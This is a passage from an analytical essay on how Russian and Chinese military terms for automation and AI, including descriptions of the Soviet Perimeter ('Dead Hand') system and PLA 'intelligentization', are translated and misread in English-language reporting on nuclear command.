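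The *Encyclopedia of the Strategic Missile Forces* (2009) gives a very broad official definition of military AI. In the English version on Knowt, it is a field of research whose products imitate human mental work in warfare, specifically taking in information and reasoning logically about it. The definition sets no minimum complexity and does not mention learning. By 2009 the missile forces were already using AI in this sense for decision support, onboard control of weapons and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from specialists. A sentence such as "the missile forces use AI for decision support" could therefore have been true in 2009 of software with no machine learning, which is quite different from what readers who learned the term from chatbots would picture.

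In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich refers to the encyclopedia's definition and adds his own distinction between AI that helps to make and implement decisions at the command level and AI on board a weapon that guides it to a target. His first category is broad, since it covers two different jobs, advising on a decision and carrying it out.

Russian law defines AI broadly, as a set of technological solutions that imitate human cognitive functions, according to an expert report published by RIA Novosti (2026). The term therefore covers both a specialized image-recognition program and a general language model. The report opposes letting AI decide on escalation, the use of force or irreversible steps, but says that AI "ne mozhet poka" (cannot yet) become the mechanism that decides. A translation that omitted *poka* would make a temporary limit look permanent.

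### Western reports of AI in nuclear command

Russian officials insist on human decisions, but Western reporters have warned that Russia may be bringing AI into its nuclear command. Defense One (2021) described a research paper suggesting that Russia may try this to persuade the United States that a first strike on Russia's leaders would not prevent retaliation. The paper also suggested that the National Defense Management Center, the military's main communications hub in a crisis, could use AI to help collect and analyze information.

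These two possibilities involve different steps. Analysis of information is decision support, which Russian officials openly favor. A system that guaranteed retaliation after the leaders' deaths would have to address how orders are transmitted, and perhaps how the decision itself is made. The phrase "AI in nuclear command and control" covers both, so a reader could mistake evidence for the first for confirmation of the second. The paper's claim about retaliation is also an inference about Russian intentions, so citations of it should keep the verbs "may try" and "could".

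Fox News covered a paper in which Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, discusses Perimeter, Russia's reserve system for sending launch orders. The reporter calls Perimeter "automatic", but Bendett infers from its survival that Russia prefers "semiautomatic, instead of fully automated, systems". He expects the nuclear forces to adopt more advanced technology alongside analysis by human operators.

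Bendett and Karakaev both describe a system in which people keep a role, but they use "automated" differently. Bendett uses it for full automation, which he implies Russia avoids, while Karakaev uses it as the more moderate term, to describe his own system. A reader comparing the two in English could easily conclude that Karakaev had admitted what Bendett thought Russia was avoiding.

Russian military scholars broadly agree that no level of AI should exclude people from the control loop of nuclear systems. Shakirov cites Igor Fazletdinov, among others, as an example. The principle is about the future, and it is weaker than it sounds in English, because in Russian control theory a person who sets goals or checks results can count as being in the loop. It would still rule out a system that nobody supervised.

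*How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, covers the armed forces more generally. It treats Russia's long effort to build automated command systems as the foundation for later autonomy, and it finds that Russia applies AI selectively, where it helps on the battlefield. That is a reasonable account of how the technologies build on one another, but the Soviet military was already using the term *avtomatizirovannaya* in 1965, and a system with that word in its name is not necessarily on its way to running without people.

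### Statements of 2025 and 2026

Podvig notes in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that Karakaev gives an interview every year for 17 December, the anniversary of the missile forces. These interviews are occasions for good news. In covering the December 2025 interview, Podvig discussed the completion of Yars deployment at Kozelsk, and TASS (2025) reported that the missile forces had more than doubled their drone fleet in a year. Neither subject concerns AI in the systems that carry launch orders.

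The fullest recent statement on AI came from Colonel General Vasily Trushin, a deputy chief of the General Staff, who spoke to the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in February 2026. In the English version, TASS's *AI to ensure military superiority for army*, he says that a person without technological support can no longer ensure "the necessary pace and speed of control". The Russian phrase, printed by Gazeta.ru (2026), is "neobkhodimye tempy i skorost' upravleniya", where *upravlenie* means commanding troops. Trushin meant that staffs need computers to keep up with the volume of data, but an English reader might think he was admitting that people are losing control.

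TASS's report ends with Trushin's remark that AI is "primarily an operator's assistant, not a decision maker". Gazeta.ru's shorter report includes his argument for speed but omits this limit on it. The word "primarily" allows for exceptions. Trushin's examples, all conventional, were drones that navigate through jamming, weapons that find targets semi-autonomously, and video analysis.

In June 2026 defense minister Andrei Belousov told graduating officers that the armed forces were introducing "elementy iskusstvennogo intellekta, robototekhnicheskie kompleksy, integrirovannye sistemy upravleniya" (elements of artificial intelligence, robotic complexes, integrated control systems). Interfax's Russian service (2026) quoted the list in full. Zvezda, the armed forces' television channel, also quoted it, but reported in its headline that the forces were introducing elements of AI into robotic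 systems, although Belousov had only listed the two side by side. Joining the first and third items in the same way would produce "AI control systems", which a foreign reader could take as news about command. Zvezda also reported his assurance that "za kazhdym algoritmom i mashinoi vsegda stoit chelovek" (behind every algorithm and machine there is always a person). That person could equally be an officer who approves each action or the engineer who wrote the program.

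The firmest promise came earlier, in August 2023, when Alexander Osadchuk, then head of the ministry's innovation directorate, told Zvezda that AI would never have the right to use weapons, though it could identify objects and offer tips for decisions (TASS, 2023). He was talking about the army in general, as were Trushin, Belousov and Shcherbinin. Their statements are evidence of what the ministry wants people to believe about its policy on AI, but they can't show how the missile forces' own equipment works.

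Silence from Russia's Defense Ministry about its nuclear systems would not prove that they contain no AI, because the ministry says little even about its conventional systems. According to Kommersant (2026), the ministry ordered about forty brigade sets of an automated tactical command system in 2018 for more than 300 billion rubles. After 2020 almost nothing appeared in public about the system's introduction, and the ministry has not said whether its troops use it in Ukraine.

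## Perimeter, the Russian system called Dead Hand

Perimeter is the reserve system that the Soviet Union built to get launch orders to its missiles after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders or cut them off. The regular system, the ASBU, is known as Kazbek, and its portable terminal is the "nuclear briefcase" that accompanies the president. Russia's Defense Ministry rarely discusses the equipment that carries nuclear orders, but according to Ryabikhin, missile forces commander Sergei Karakaev confirmed to a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty. Almost all other public information comes from retired officers and engineers and from the few researchers who interviewed them.

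Writers have called Perimeter automatic, semi-automatic, automated and "totally automated". Translators caused some of this confusion, but some of the most influential descriptions were originally written in English, and Russian journalists have also called the system automatic.

### From activation to launch

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles launched forty minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, later interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and US officials corroborated key details. Blair (1993) explained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times opinion article, that the Soviet General Staff had been testing Perimeter end to end.

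The General Staff sent an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message included part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order by radio to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 launched from its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

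In a war, several conditions would have to be met between the activation and the order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the reference book on Russia's nuclear forces that Podvig edited (2001), lists them most clearly. The supreme commander, today the president, must have authorized this kind of strike beforehand. He would probably do so early in the conflict, together with a "preliminary command" that connects all the links of the command system so that it can carry a launch order. Equipment must then confirm that contact with him is lost, and detectors, apparently including seismic ones, must record nuclear explosions on national territory. Once these conditions are met, officers at the central command center or a reserve one can launch missiles using their own codes. The chapter gives these as conditions for the command system in general and treats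 Perimeter as one channel for the resulting order, whereas Blair describes the checks as part of Perimeter itself.

The order goes to command rockets, whose transmitters broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile bases for 20 to 50 minutes, so the order can arrive even if every other link is gone. Silo missiles can then launch without any action by the crews at their regimental command posts. Blair adds that truck-mounted mobile missiles would fire the same way. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too, directly or through relay stations.

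| Step | Who or what acts | Do the accounts agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Activating the system in advance | A person | Yes, though they differ on whether it is the supreme commander or the General Staff |
| Checking whether communications have failed | Automatic | Yes |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Automatic | Mostly; some writers doubt that the detectors ever became part of Perimeter |
| Ordering the command rockets to launch | Officers on duty | No |
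| Broadcasting the order in flight | Automatic | Yes |
| Launching the silo missiles | Automatic | Yes |

So "automatic" fairly describes most of the steps, and the argument over whether it describes the whole system is about the officers on duty.

### The officers in the bunker

In Blair's 1993 article, a small crew carries out only "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest of the apparatus is "totally automated". The equipment forms the launch order, adds the unlock codes and transmits both through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets record the instructions and "automatically fire themselves". In Podvig's book, by contrast, the command rockets launch on "a human order".

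Later accounts also have people giving the launch order, but they disagree about how many. In David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), three surviving duty officers make the decision in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground. Blair wrote in the Washington Post in 2003 that the reserve command post was inside Kosvinsky mountain in the Urals. Slate paraphrased him in 2007 as saying that the system would give a single person there the authority to launch the entire arsenal.

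These numbers may belong to different bunkers or different years. It matters more whether the crew could refuse, and the accounts may disagree less about that than they seem to. The Independent's review *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman* describes "relatively junior duty officers" who would press the button under certain conditions, with no communication with the outside world. Such officers could physically decline to act. But their instruments would show that the leadership had gone silent and that warheads had exploded, the supreme commander would have approved the strike in advance, and they would have nobody to ask. Their work can reasonably be called mechanical if one expects them to follow their training, or a human decision because no order leaves the bunker unless they act.

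It is also not unusual for officers to hold this kind of authority. Blair pointed out that American commanders had traditionally been able to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He thought the American system had "less technical gadgetry" and spread launch authority more widely. The Soviet designers used instruments to check for these conditions, and their system needed far fewer people to send the order.

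There is less public evidence about Perimeter than the number of accounts suggests. According to a note in Podvig's book, there is almost no information about Russian nuclear command, and the chapter relies on a few open publications. The main ones are a 1995 book by Blair, two 1994 works by the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich, and an article by Steven Zaloga. Because the chapter draws on Yarynich, its agreement with him does not independently confirm his account.

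The sources also conflict on simple facts. Blair wrote in 2003 that the system became operational in 1984, a review quoted in Slate gives January 1985, and Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Defense Ministry's website. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, wrote in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter went off duty in June 1995 at American insistence. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, from Russian Defense Policy, a blog that translates and summarizes Russian military news, reports his account and a later statement by Viktor Yesin, who headed the missile forces' main staff in the 1990s. Yesin said in November 2018 that Perimeter was functioning and had even been improved. Karakaev and Yesin were better placed to know than Timoshenko, but both also had reason to assure potential enemies that retaliation would work.

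### The automatic design that Soviet leaders rejected

Writers disagree partly because they are describing two different designs. In the original plan, according to the chapter in Podvig's book, the supreme commander would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. He could cancel if the warning turned out to be false, and retaliation would still follow if he was dead.

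In this plan, silence would trigger a launch. Scharre and Horowitz would describe the leader as "on the loop" while he was alive and able to reach the equipment. After his death, people would be out of the loop, because no duty officers would be involved between the end of the countdown and the launch.

*The Independent*'s review of Hoffman's book quotes his description of the design, in which computers would store the warning and attack data, then "order the retaliation without human control". According to Kirkus Reviews, Hoffman found that Soviet commanders worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience. Removing the operators would remove the possibility of refusal.

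The plan's obvious danger was that the leader might be alive but unable to stop the countdown, for example because of a broken link. The chapter says that Soviet officials took this into account when deciding how to deploy Perimeter, and that "by all indications" they never deployed the version that launched its rockets automatically. Hoffman likewise writes that Soviet leaders had second thoughts and built a "semi-automatic" system instead.

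"By all indications" is weaker than "certainly", and the chapter leaves one possibility open. It suggests, as a guess, that guaranteed launch may have been among the functions reserved for a very strong command center that the Soviet Union had begun to build under Yamantau mountain. Still, a careful writer would say that the available evidence is against a fully automatic Perimeter, but would not call the idea a myth, because Soviet engineers did design such a system.

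### Blair, Yarynich and the word "automatic"

English readers first learned of the system from Blair's article of 8 October 1993. He wrote that the Soviet invention allowed thousands of warheads "to be launched automatically if the top nuclear commanders were killed". Blair was an American writing in English, and by "totally automated" he meant that people took no part, which is the ISO/IEC sense of the word but not the sense of *avtomatizirovannyi*. Some of his informants may have said *avtomatizirovannaya*, but the article doesn't show which words they used, so a translation error is only a guess.

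Blair's description of the crew was easily lost, even without any translation from Russian. The Independent reported the next day that Boris Yeltsin had inherited a "Doomsday machine" that could trigger a counterstrike after the human leadership had been obliterated. The reporter attributed the claim to Blair, with the caution "is to be believed". Reason's *Dr. Strangelaunch* turned the claim into an "acknowledgment" of a doomsday machine able to launch automatically, as though Moscow had confirmed it.

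Yarynich answered Blair in the New York Times in February 1994, in "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, but this one fits his view well, since a person must release a gun's safety catch before the gun will fire. He made his case at greater length in 2003 in *C3*, a book on nuclear command and control, where he called for official and independent experts in Russia, the United States and elsewhere to cooperate on the subject and discuss it in public.

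The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Yarynich in Washington in 2009. Yarynich was still nervous enough to look over his shoulder in a restaurant, and *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) quotes him whispering that Perimeter was "very, very nice". He maintained that the Soviet Union had rejected automatic designs and kept at least one person in the process.

Yarynich also had an unusual account of what Perimeter was for. Commentators often compare it with the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which detonates bombs by itself and fails to deter anybody because the Soviet government has kept it secret. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, which raises the question of whom it was supposed to deter. Thompson reported that Yarynich believed it was meant to deter the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who receives a doubtful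 warning and fears losing his missiles is under pressure to fire at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. Yarynich thought Perimeter had served this purpose well, and he wondered whether publicity might now let it deter foreign enemies too.

The argument depends on the system being reliable but doesn't require it to be fully automatic. A leader needs to trust that the order will go out, and a crew that is very likely to obey gives him most of that assurance. But the argument also gives Yarynich's side a reason to describe the crew favorably, because a system safe enough to calm a leader in a crisis can't also be liable to start a war by mistake.

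By 2003 Blair's wording had moved closer to Yarynich's. In the Washington Post he wrote of a network that would ensure "semi-automatic retaliation" to an attack on the leadership. Slate's writer noticed the difference and explained that the system needs a person to carry out the last step. But the earlier phrases remained in use. The same Slate article quotes a book review, published that summer, that put a computer system "similar to the one in *Dr. Strangelove*" at the center of Perimeter.

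### Several things called Dead Hand

The Russian name *Mertvaya Ruka* means "dead hand", so the nickname is translated correctly, but writers use it for different things.

In 1993, "dead hand" was hardly a name. Blair wrote of "spasms of the dead hand of the Soviet leadership" unleashing a counterstrike, meaning the hand of the dead leaders. By 2003 he was referring to a "dead hand" communications network. Hoffman uses Dead Hand for the fully automatic design, which is why *The Independent*'s reviewer could write that Dead Hand "was dropped" and that Perimeter came into service in 1985. But Thompson reports that some people called Perimeter itself *Mertvaya Ruka*. Timoshenko describes Dead Hand as a component of Perimeter. Ryabikhin says Dead Hand is the name Western media use, and the Russian agency Interfax-AVN also presents it as the English name in the November 2018 report that carried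 Yesin's statement.

"Dead Hand was fully automatic" is therefore true in Hoffman's usage and probably false in Thompson's. A reader who combines the two usages will believe that Russia has a fully automatic system in service. Hunt comes close to this in his review of Hoffman's book, where he writes that its title comes from "a real-world doomsday machine", a computer network that the Soviet Union built. English readers may also associate the name with a dead man's switch, a device that acts when its operator lets go. That describes the rejected design well, because it would have launched unless someone ordered it to stop.

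Timoshenko's article shows that Russian writers exaggerate too. In the blog's English version, Perimeter "evaluated the situation and made decisions independently", and after the command rockets had broadcast their signal, the missile launchers would work "in automatic mode". The Russian for "automatic mode" would be *avtomaticheskii rezhim*, and that description of the launchers matches every other account. The claim about independent decisions contradicts the accounts that include duty officers. Timoshenko himself had doubts about how a machine could detect the right moment, and wrote that many conditions could stop the system from operating.

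A faithful English translation of this article would describe a machine that decides on nuclear war, because the error, if it is one, was already in *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. It may not have started in Russia, since Timoshenko mentions the New York Times coverage of 1993 and says that the United States had learned about Perimeter that year from one of its developers. When a Russian newspaper repeats an American report, readers can easily mistake it for independent Russian confirmation. The Moscow Times (2020), an English-language paper, likewise cited unnamed "reports" of a system that would "automatically trigger" missile launches.

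Interfax-AVN used more cautious language, at least in translation. It called Perimeter "an automated command and control system for a massive nuclear retaliatory strike". Ryabikhin's phrase, "an automated complex for managing a massive retaliatory nuclear strike", is nearly the same, and both probably derive from the same Russian phrase. If that phrase used *avtomatizirovannyi*, the English is right and the description leaves room for the duty officers. If it used *avtomaticheskii*, the translators made Perimeter sound milder than the Russian did. Ryabikhin added "computer aided" in brackets when he described Kazbek but not when he described Perimeter, so his wording doesn't show which adjective the Russian used.

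"Managing" a strike, presumably from *upravlenie*, may mean only sending the orders, which is what the command rockets do.

### Three English words in a Fox News report

The 2024 Fox News report on Samuel Bendett's paper has no Russian original, because the reporter and Bendett both wrote in English. It's still useful to ask which Russian word would express each meaning.

| Words in the report | Whose words | Meaning | Russian equivalent |
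|---|---|---|---|
| "Automatic nuclear weapons control system" | The reporter's | The system works without people | *avtomaticheskaya* |
| "Semiautomatic" | Bendett's | People and machines share the work | *poluavtomaticheskaya*, or *avtomatizirovannaya* under the 1990 standard |
| "Fully automated" | Bendett's | The system works without people | *avtomaticheskaya* |
| "Semiautomated decisions" | The reporter's summary of Bendett | Machines help people to decide | *avtomatizirovannye*, if any single word will do |

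"Automatic" and "fully automated" mean the same thing here, so the reporter's sentence puts Perimeter in the category Bendett is trying to distinguish it from. A careless translation into Russian would add another mistake. "Fully automated" looks like *polnost'yu avtomatizirovannaya*, which a Russian engineer could take to mean a system in which people still work, with computer support for every job. The translation would then lose Bendett's warning about machines without people.

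The order of the sentences misleads more than the adjectives do. The reporter writes that AI would help Russian officials if the political leadership were incapacitated, then begins the next sentence with "The system, called Perimeter". The passage mentions no other system, so readers will naturally take Perimeter to be the AI. In the quoted words, Bendett does not call Perimeter an AI. He gives Yarynich's reason for having it, which is that it removes the pressure to decide quickly and so reduces the risk of miscalculation.

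Others have called Perimeter an AI outright. The website Engadget published an extract by Imbrie and Buchanan from a 2021 book under the headline *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*. The extract opens with Stanislav Petrov, the officer who in September 1983 correctly treated a satellite warning as a false alarm. But Petrov was judging an early-warning report, a different task from Perimeter's and on different equipment, and Perimeter entered service later, according to every published date. Ryabikhin mentions "unconfirmed information" that Perimeter's central component runs on AI software. Checking whether a phone line is dead and whether the ground has shaken takes only simple rules, though these might count as AI under the missile forces' own broad definition.

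### An American proposal and a Russian taunt

In August 2019 two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose among responses that people had decided on in advance, and direct the forces to carry them out.

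The proposal is closer to the design that Soviet leaders apparently turned down than to the one they built, although its title suggests that America would be copying Russia. If the machine makes the selection, even from a list the president has approved, nobody has the role of Perimeter's duty officers. Readers who know Perimeter only by its nickname will struggle to see how far the proposal goes beyond it.

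In July 2025, during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev told him in a Telegram post to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, and appears to have called it nonexistent in the same phrase. Russian readers are meant to recognize the sarcasm. An English report that omits "nonexistent" turns the post into a plain nuclear threat, while one that keeps the word but loses the sarcasm has Medvedev denying the existence of a system that Karakaev had confirmed fourteen years earlier. "Fabled" is a reasonable compromise because it can mean legendary or invented. The post is poor evidence about the equipment, because Medvedev did not describe any step in its operation and used the popular nickname, which in both Russian and English can mean either the system in service or the one that nobody deployed.

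### What "there is always a human" leaves out

Stefanovich writes that it seems theoretically possible to issue and execute launch orders autonomously through Perimeter, but that "a human always remains part of the decision-making chain". He adds that fully automating the retaliatory strike is technologically feasible, and that giving authority to machines "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates quickly. Soviet planners had already considered the idea once.

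The assurance that a human is in the chain is probably true, but it rules out less than it seems to. The rejected design also had a human in the chain, because the supreme commander had to activate it. A future Russian system could launch without any duty officer and still be consistent with the assurance, as long as a person had switched it on.

It also doesn't indicate how many people Perimeter removes from the launch process. An ordinary launch through Kazbek requires codes from at least two of the three briefcases held by the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. In Timoshenko's description, crews then turn their keys and press their launch buttons. Through Perimeter, one order from a few officers in one bunker can launch silo missiles across the country without their crews, who then have no chance to hesitate.

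The officers who remain depend on instruments for their information. Stefanovich worries more about this dependence than about machines with formal authority. The Perimeter crew would be an extreme case, since it would have lost contact with everyone who could contradict the sensors.

Something similar may be true at the other end of the process, where the supreme commander decides whether to activate Perimeter. He would probably do so after a warning, and Ryabikhin describes early-warning equipment that leaves its operators very little to do. The satellite system's designers first planned a visual channel through which an operator would help evaluate the data, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified people had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. The equipment now sets the threat level automatically, though an operator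 can report over a separate channel that the warning looks wrong and argue for blocking it.

This seems to contradict Sergei Suchkov's account of his staff deciding whether the launch of a North Korean missile was genuine. The chapter in Podvig's book suggests how both could be accurate. Officers at two command posts would probably have to confirm a satellite warning before it went further. But if the number of indications passed a certain minimum, the warning might go to the highest levels automatically, without their confirmation. So in the kind of attack the Soviet Union built Perimeter for, Suchkov's officers might be reading the warning at the same time as the president.

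## Chinese terms for automation, informatization and intelligentization

Chinese has no pair of words that matches the Russian *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated) and *avtomaticheskii* (automatic). China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernization with nouns ending in *-hua*, none of which indicates whether people take part in the work. English translations of these nouns range from "smart" to "intelligentized". A reader who finds "command automation" or "intelligentized command" in an article about nuclear weapons could easily conclude that China has given machines the authority to command.

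### The suffix -hua

The suffix works roughly like the English "-ization", so *xiandai* ("modern") becomes *xiandaihua* ("modernization"). The table lists the terms that matter most here, including *zizhu*, which has no suffix.

| Term | Characters | Literal gloss | Use in military texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zidonghua* | 自动化 | self-moving + -ization | Automation, or making something automatic |
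| *zhihui zidonghua* | 指挥自动化 | command + automation | Computerized command, communications and intelligence systems |
| *xinxihua* | 信息化 | information + -ization | Building forces around information networks |
| *zhinenghua* | 智能化 | intelligence + -ization | Spreading AI and related technology through forces and warfare |
| *zizhu* | 自主 | being one's own master | Autonomous, independent or home-grown |

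*Zidong* means "automatic", as in an automatic door. *Zidonghua* is broader and covers both the state of being automated and the process of becoming so. Chinese words don't change their endings, so when *zidonghua* comes before the word for "system", a translator can defensibly write "automation system", "automated system" or "automatic system". A Chinese author who wants to be exact has to add a qualifier, such as *ban* (half) for "semi-automatic" or *quan* (whole) for "fully automatic".

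English also tends to make the process look finished. "Informatized" and "intelligentized" have the form of past participles, like "motorized", which describes a division that already has its trucks. The Chinese suffix marks a direction of change without specifying how far the change has gone, and the PLA has spent decades on *xinxihua*.

### Command automation began in the nuclear missile force

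The PLA first attempted *zhihui zidonghua* (command automation) in the Second Artillery, the force that operated China's nuclear missiles and became the Rocket Force in 2016. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, traces this effort to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project there. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, extended the work to the rest of the PLA in 1978. Kania describes the term as comparable to C3, the American abbreviation for command, control and communications.

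According to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019), the engineers' first obstacles were unreliable computers and the difficulty of typing Chinese. During a missile test in October 1985, the Second Artillery tried out a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters, using it to transmit the commander's spoken instructions to the people carrying them out. So at that stage "command automation" in a nuclear force meant something close to a teleprinter.

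By the early 2000s the system also transmitted orders, combined intelligence from different sources and monitored launches in real time. A commander in Beijing could watch live video of a distant unit preparing a missile, with maps and weather data at hand, and then issue an order. The system's "skip-echelon" function let headquarters send an order directly to a brigade, a battalion or even a launch company. The Russian system that SatNews described in 2013 similarly bypasses intermediate levels.

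None of this involves the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cunningham writes that the top military leaders on the Central Military Commission and the top political leaders on the Politburo Standing Committee must authorize any alert or use of nuclear weapons. She found no evidence that they had delegated this authority in advance, even as a precaution against being killed in an attack. In peacetime the missile force stored its warheads separately from its missiles, in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. If a unit lost all its communications, officers might bring the order in person. Her account dates from 2019 and can't show what China does now, but it is good evidence of what Chinese officers meant by command automation in the years when they used the term most.

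A literal translation hides nearly all of this. *Zhihui* is "command" and *zidonghua* can be "making automatic", so "making command automatic" is a fair word-for-word translation, but it sounds like a plan to replace the commander. Kania mentions a set of *Command Automation Regulations* that the Central Military Commission issued as it tried to standardize incompatible systems. From the English title, a reader could mistake them for rules on handing command to machines.

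| English rendering | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| Command automation | Machines are taking over the commander's work |
| Automatic command system | A machine gives the orders |
| Automated command system | Officers work with computers or, on ISO/IEC's definition, no officers are involved |
| Computerized command system | Officers command with the help of computers |

"Computerized" is the safest of these for a general reader, though it says nothing about relays that no longer have anyone in them.

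Americans use the English noun just as loosely. Taiwan's defense ministry published a Chinese translation of *Command Post Automation* (Tunnell 2023), an article from the US Army's journal *Military Review*, and the translator rendered "automation" as *zidonghua*. In the Chinese version, command post automation means using digital technology to make decision-making faster and better, above all with an electronic system for managing documents. Tunnell complains that headquarters staffs have computers but still rely on obscure manual procedures. Readers of the article would not think that he wants a computer to command a brigade, but they interpret the same noun less charitably in an article about Chinese missiles.

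The PLA later changed the name, and Chinese authors now usually write *zhihui xinxi xitong* (指挥信息系统, command information system). Kania compares this term to C4ISR, an American abbreviation that adds computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance to C3. The old term was still in official titles in the early 2000s. The new one fits what the PLA was then trying to build, a joint platform to replace separate systems that could not share information. Translators of texts from the changeover should check the PLA's official glossary of military terms, the *Junyu* (军语), in the edition that was current when the author wrote.

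Equipment now called a "command information system" does more without human help than the equipment under the old name did. In English, however, the new name suggests screens and databases, so the change could look like a move away from automation. The older English term exaggerates the machine's role in the decision, and the newer one is likely to understate its role in transmission.

### Informatization

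*Xinxihua* entered Chinese military doctrine around 2003. According to a chronology in NIDS (2022), a report from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, "local wars under the conditions of informationization" then replaced "local wars under high-technology conditions". The word is translated as "informationization", "informatization" or "informatized". The official English version of Xi Jinping's report to the 2017 party congress instead uses "IT application", which few readers would connect with a theory of warfare.

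*Xinxihua* isn't specifically military. A Chinese textbook chapter that CSIS published in both languages refers to the *xinxihua* of society, with electricity, finance, transport and medical care as examples. Kania explains that in the PLA it meant using information technology to support every kind of military capability. *Informatization and the Chinese People's Liberation Army Navy* (Erickson and Chase, 2011) associates it with linking a navy's sensors, communications and command, which again fall under C4ISR.

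In testimony to a US congressional commission, Dahm (2024) denied that informationized warfare is "uniquely Chinese" and called it a copy of an established American playbook of blinding and deafening the enemy, then picking off his disconnected forces from a distance. Readers may suppose the idea is foreign because the English word looks so foreign. The correction is useful because "network-centric warfare", the American term for much the same thing, is not usually taken to mean that a network makes the command decisions.

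*Xinxihua* (informatization) doesn't determine who makes decisions. A commander with better networks can pass information down so that junior officers act on their own, or can use it to supervise them more closely. The Second Artillery's system, which let headquarters communicate directly with a single launch company, served to tighten supervision.

### Smart, intelligent and intelligentized

*Zhineng* is the "intelligence" in *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), artificial intelligence, and also the "smart" in the Chinese for "smartphone". Both "intelligent" and "smart" are therefore ordinary translations, and China's official translators have used both for *zhinenghua*. In the English versions, the 2015 defense white paper described weapons as becoming "smart", Xi's 2017 report called for faster development of an "intelligent military", the 2019 white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the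 horizon, and Xi's report to the 2022 party congress listed "the application of smart technologies" alongside mechanization and informatization.

Foreign analysts mostly write "intelligentized" and "intelligentization". The words are ugly, but readers can tell from them that the Chinese author is using a fixed term, and people who read only English can follow that term from one document to the next. "Smart technologies" is easier to read but much easier to overlook, because it also describes ordinary household devices. "Intelligent warfare" can be misread as warfare conducted cleverly.

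Arms makers add to the variety of English terms. Defense One reported in March 2025 on products that the Chinese state company Norinco had shown at an air show, including an "Intelligent Precision Strike System", an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade" and a "Smart Digital-Enabled Command and Control System". "Intelligent", "AI-Enabled" and "Smart" could well all be translations of *zhineng* or *zhinenghua*. If so, one Chinese term has become three English ones, which is the opposite of flattening, and a reader may look for a technical difference between "smart" and "AI-enabled" that does not exist in the Chinese.

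In English, "intelligence" can also mean the information spies collect, which in Chinese is *qingbao*, not *zhineng*. In 2019 the army's newspaper published an article whose title Kania translates as "Military Big Data: An Accelerator of Military Intelligence Transformation". The Chinese has *junshi zhineng*, so the article is about military AI, but most English readers would expect one about reorganizing the intelligence services. The English version of the chapter that CSIS published mistakenly refers to kinds of deterrence related to "national and military intelligence", where the Chinese has *guoqing junqing*, national and military conditions. Searching English translations for "intelligence" will therefore turn up passages about AI and espionage, as well as mistranslations.

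### What the PLA puts under zhinenghua

The earliest descriptions of intelligentization were about handling information. According to *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), an article on the website The Strategy Bridge, the PLA had first put computers into individual weapons and then connected them. The next step, intelligentization, would allow it to process and use information at scale and at machine speed. The national AI plan that China's government issued in July 2017 mentions support for command decision-making and for *junshi tuiyan*, meaning war games and simulations. English versions often translate *junshi tuiyan* as "military deduction", which suggests a computer reasoning its way to a conclusion.

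Since then the term has become broader. RAND (2026) defines intelligentization as Xi's priority of integrating AI into military operations and strategy. Kania's examples include satellites that analyze their own images, software that plays war games against officers, programs that match weapons to targets, and language models that read open sources or draft possible courses of action. Some of these systems prepare information for a person, and others might select a target. *Zhinenghua* applies to both because it describes the technology, not the authority people give it. The same is true of the Russian *intellektualizatsiya*.

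Intelligentization also refers to the future, at least officially. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, point out that China's current military guidelines still define the prevailing form of warfare as informatized. They add that China, unlike Russia, has published no strategy document devoted to military AI. So a Chinese officer writing about intelligentized warfare is usually describing something he expects, and an English sentence in the present tense can make his forecast read as a description of what already exists.

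The textbook chapter supports this for nuclear weapons, as far as one chapter can. It matches a passage that *Understanding Weishe* (Rice 2025) quotes from the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which China's National Defense University publishes. The chapter mentions war under conditions of informatization and intelligentization when it discusses deterrence in space. Its discussion of nuclear deterrence covers the size of arsenals, the fear of retaliation and the limits of threats that nobody wants to carry out, and doesn't use *zhinenghua*.

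### One sentence from the 2022 party congress

Xi's report to the October 2022 party congress mentions the strategic forces and intelligent weapons close together in one sentence. Kania and Rice have both translated it, and Kania's quotation starts one clause later than Rice's.

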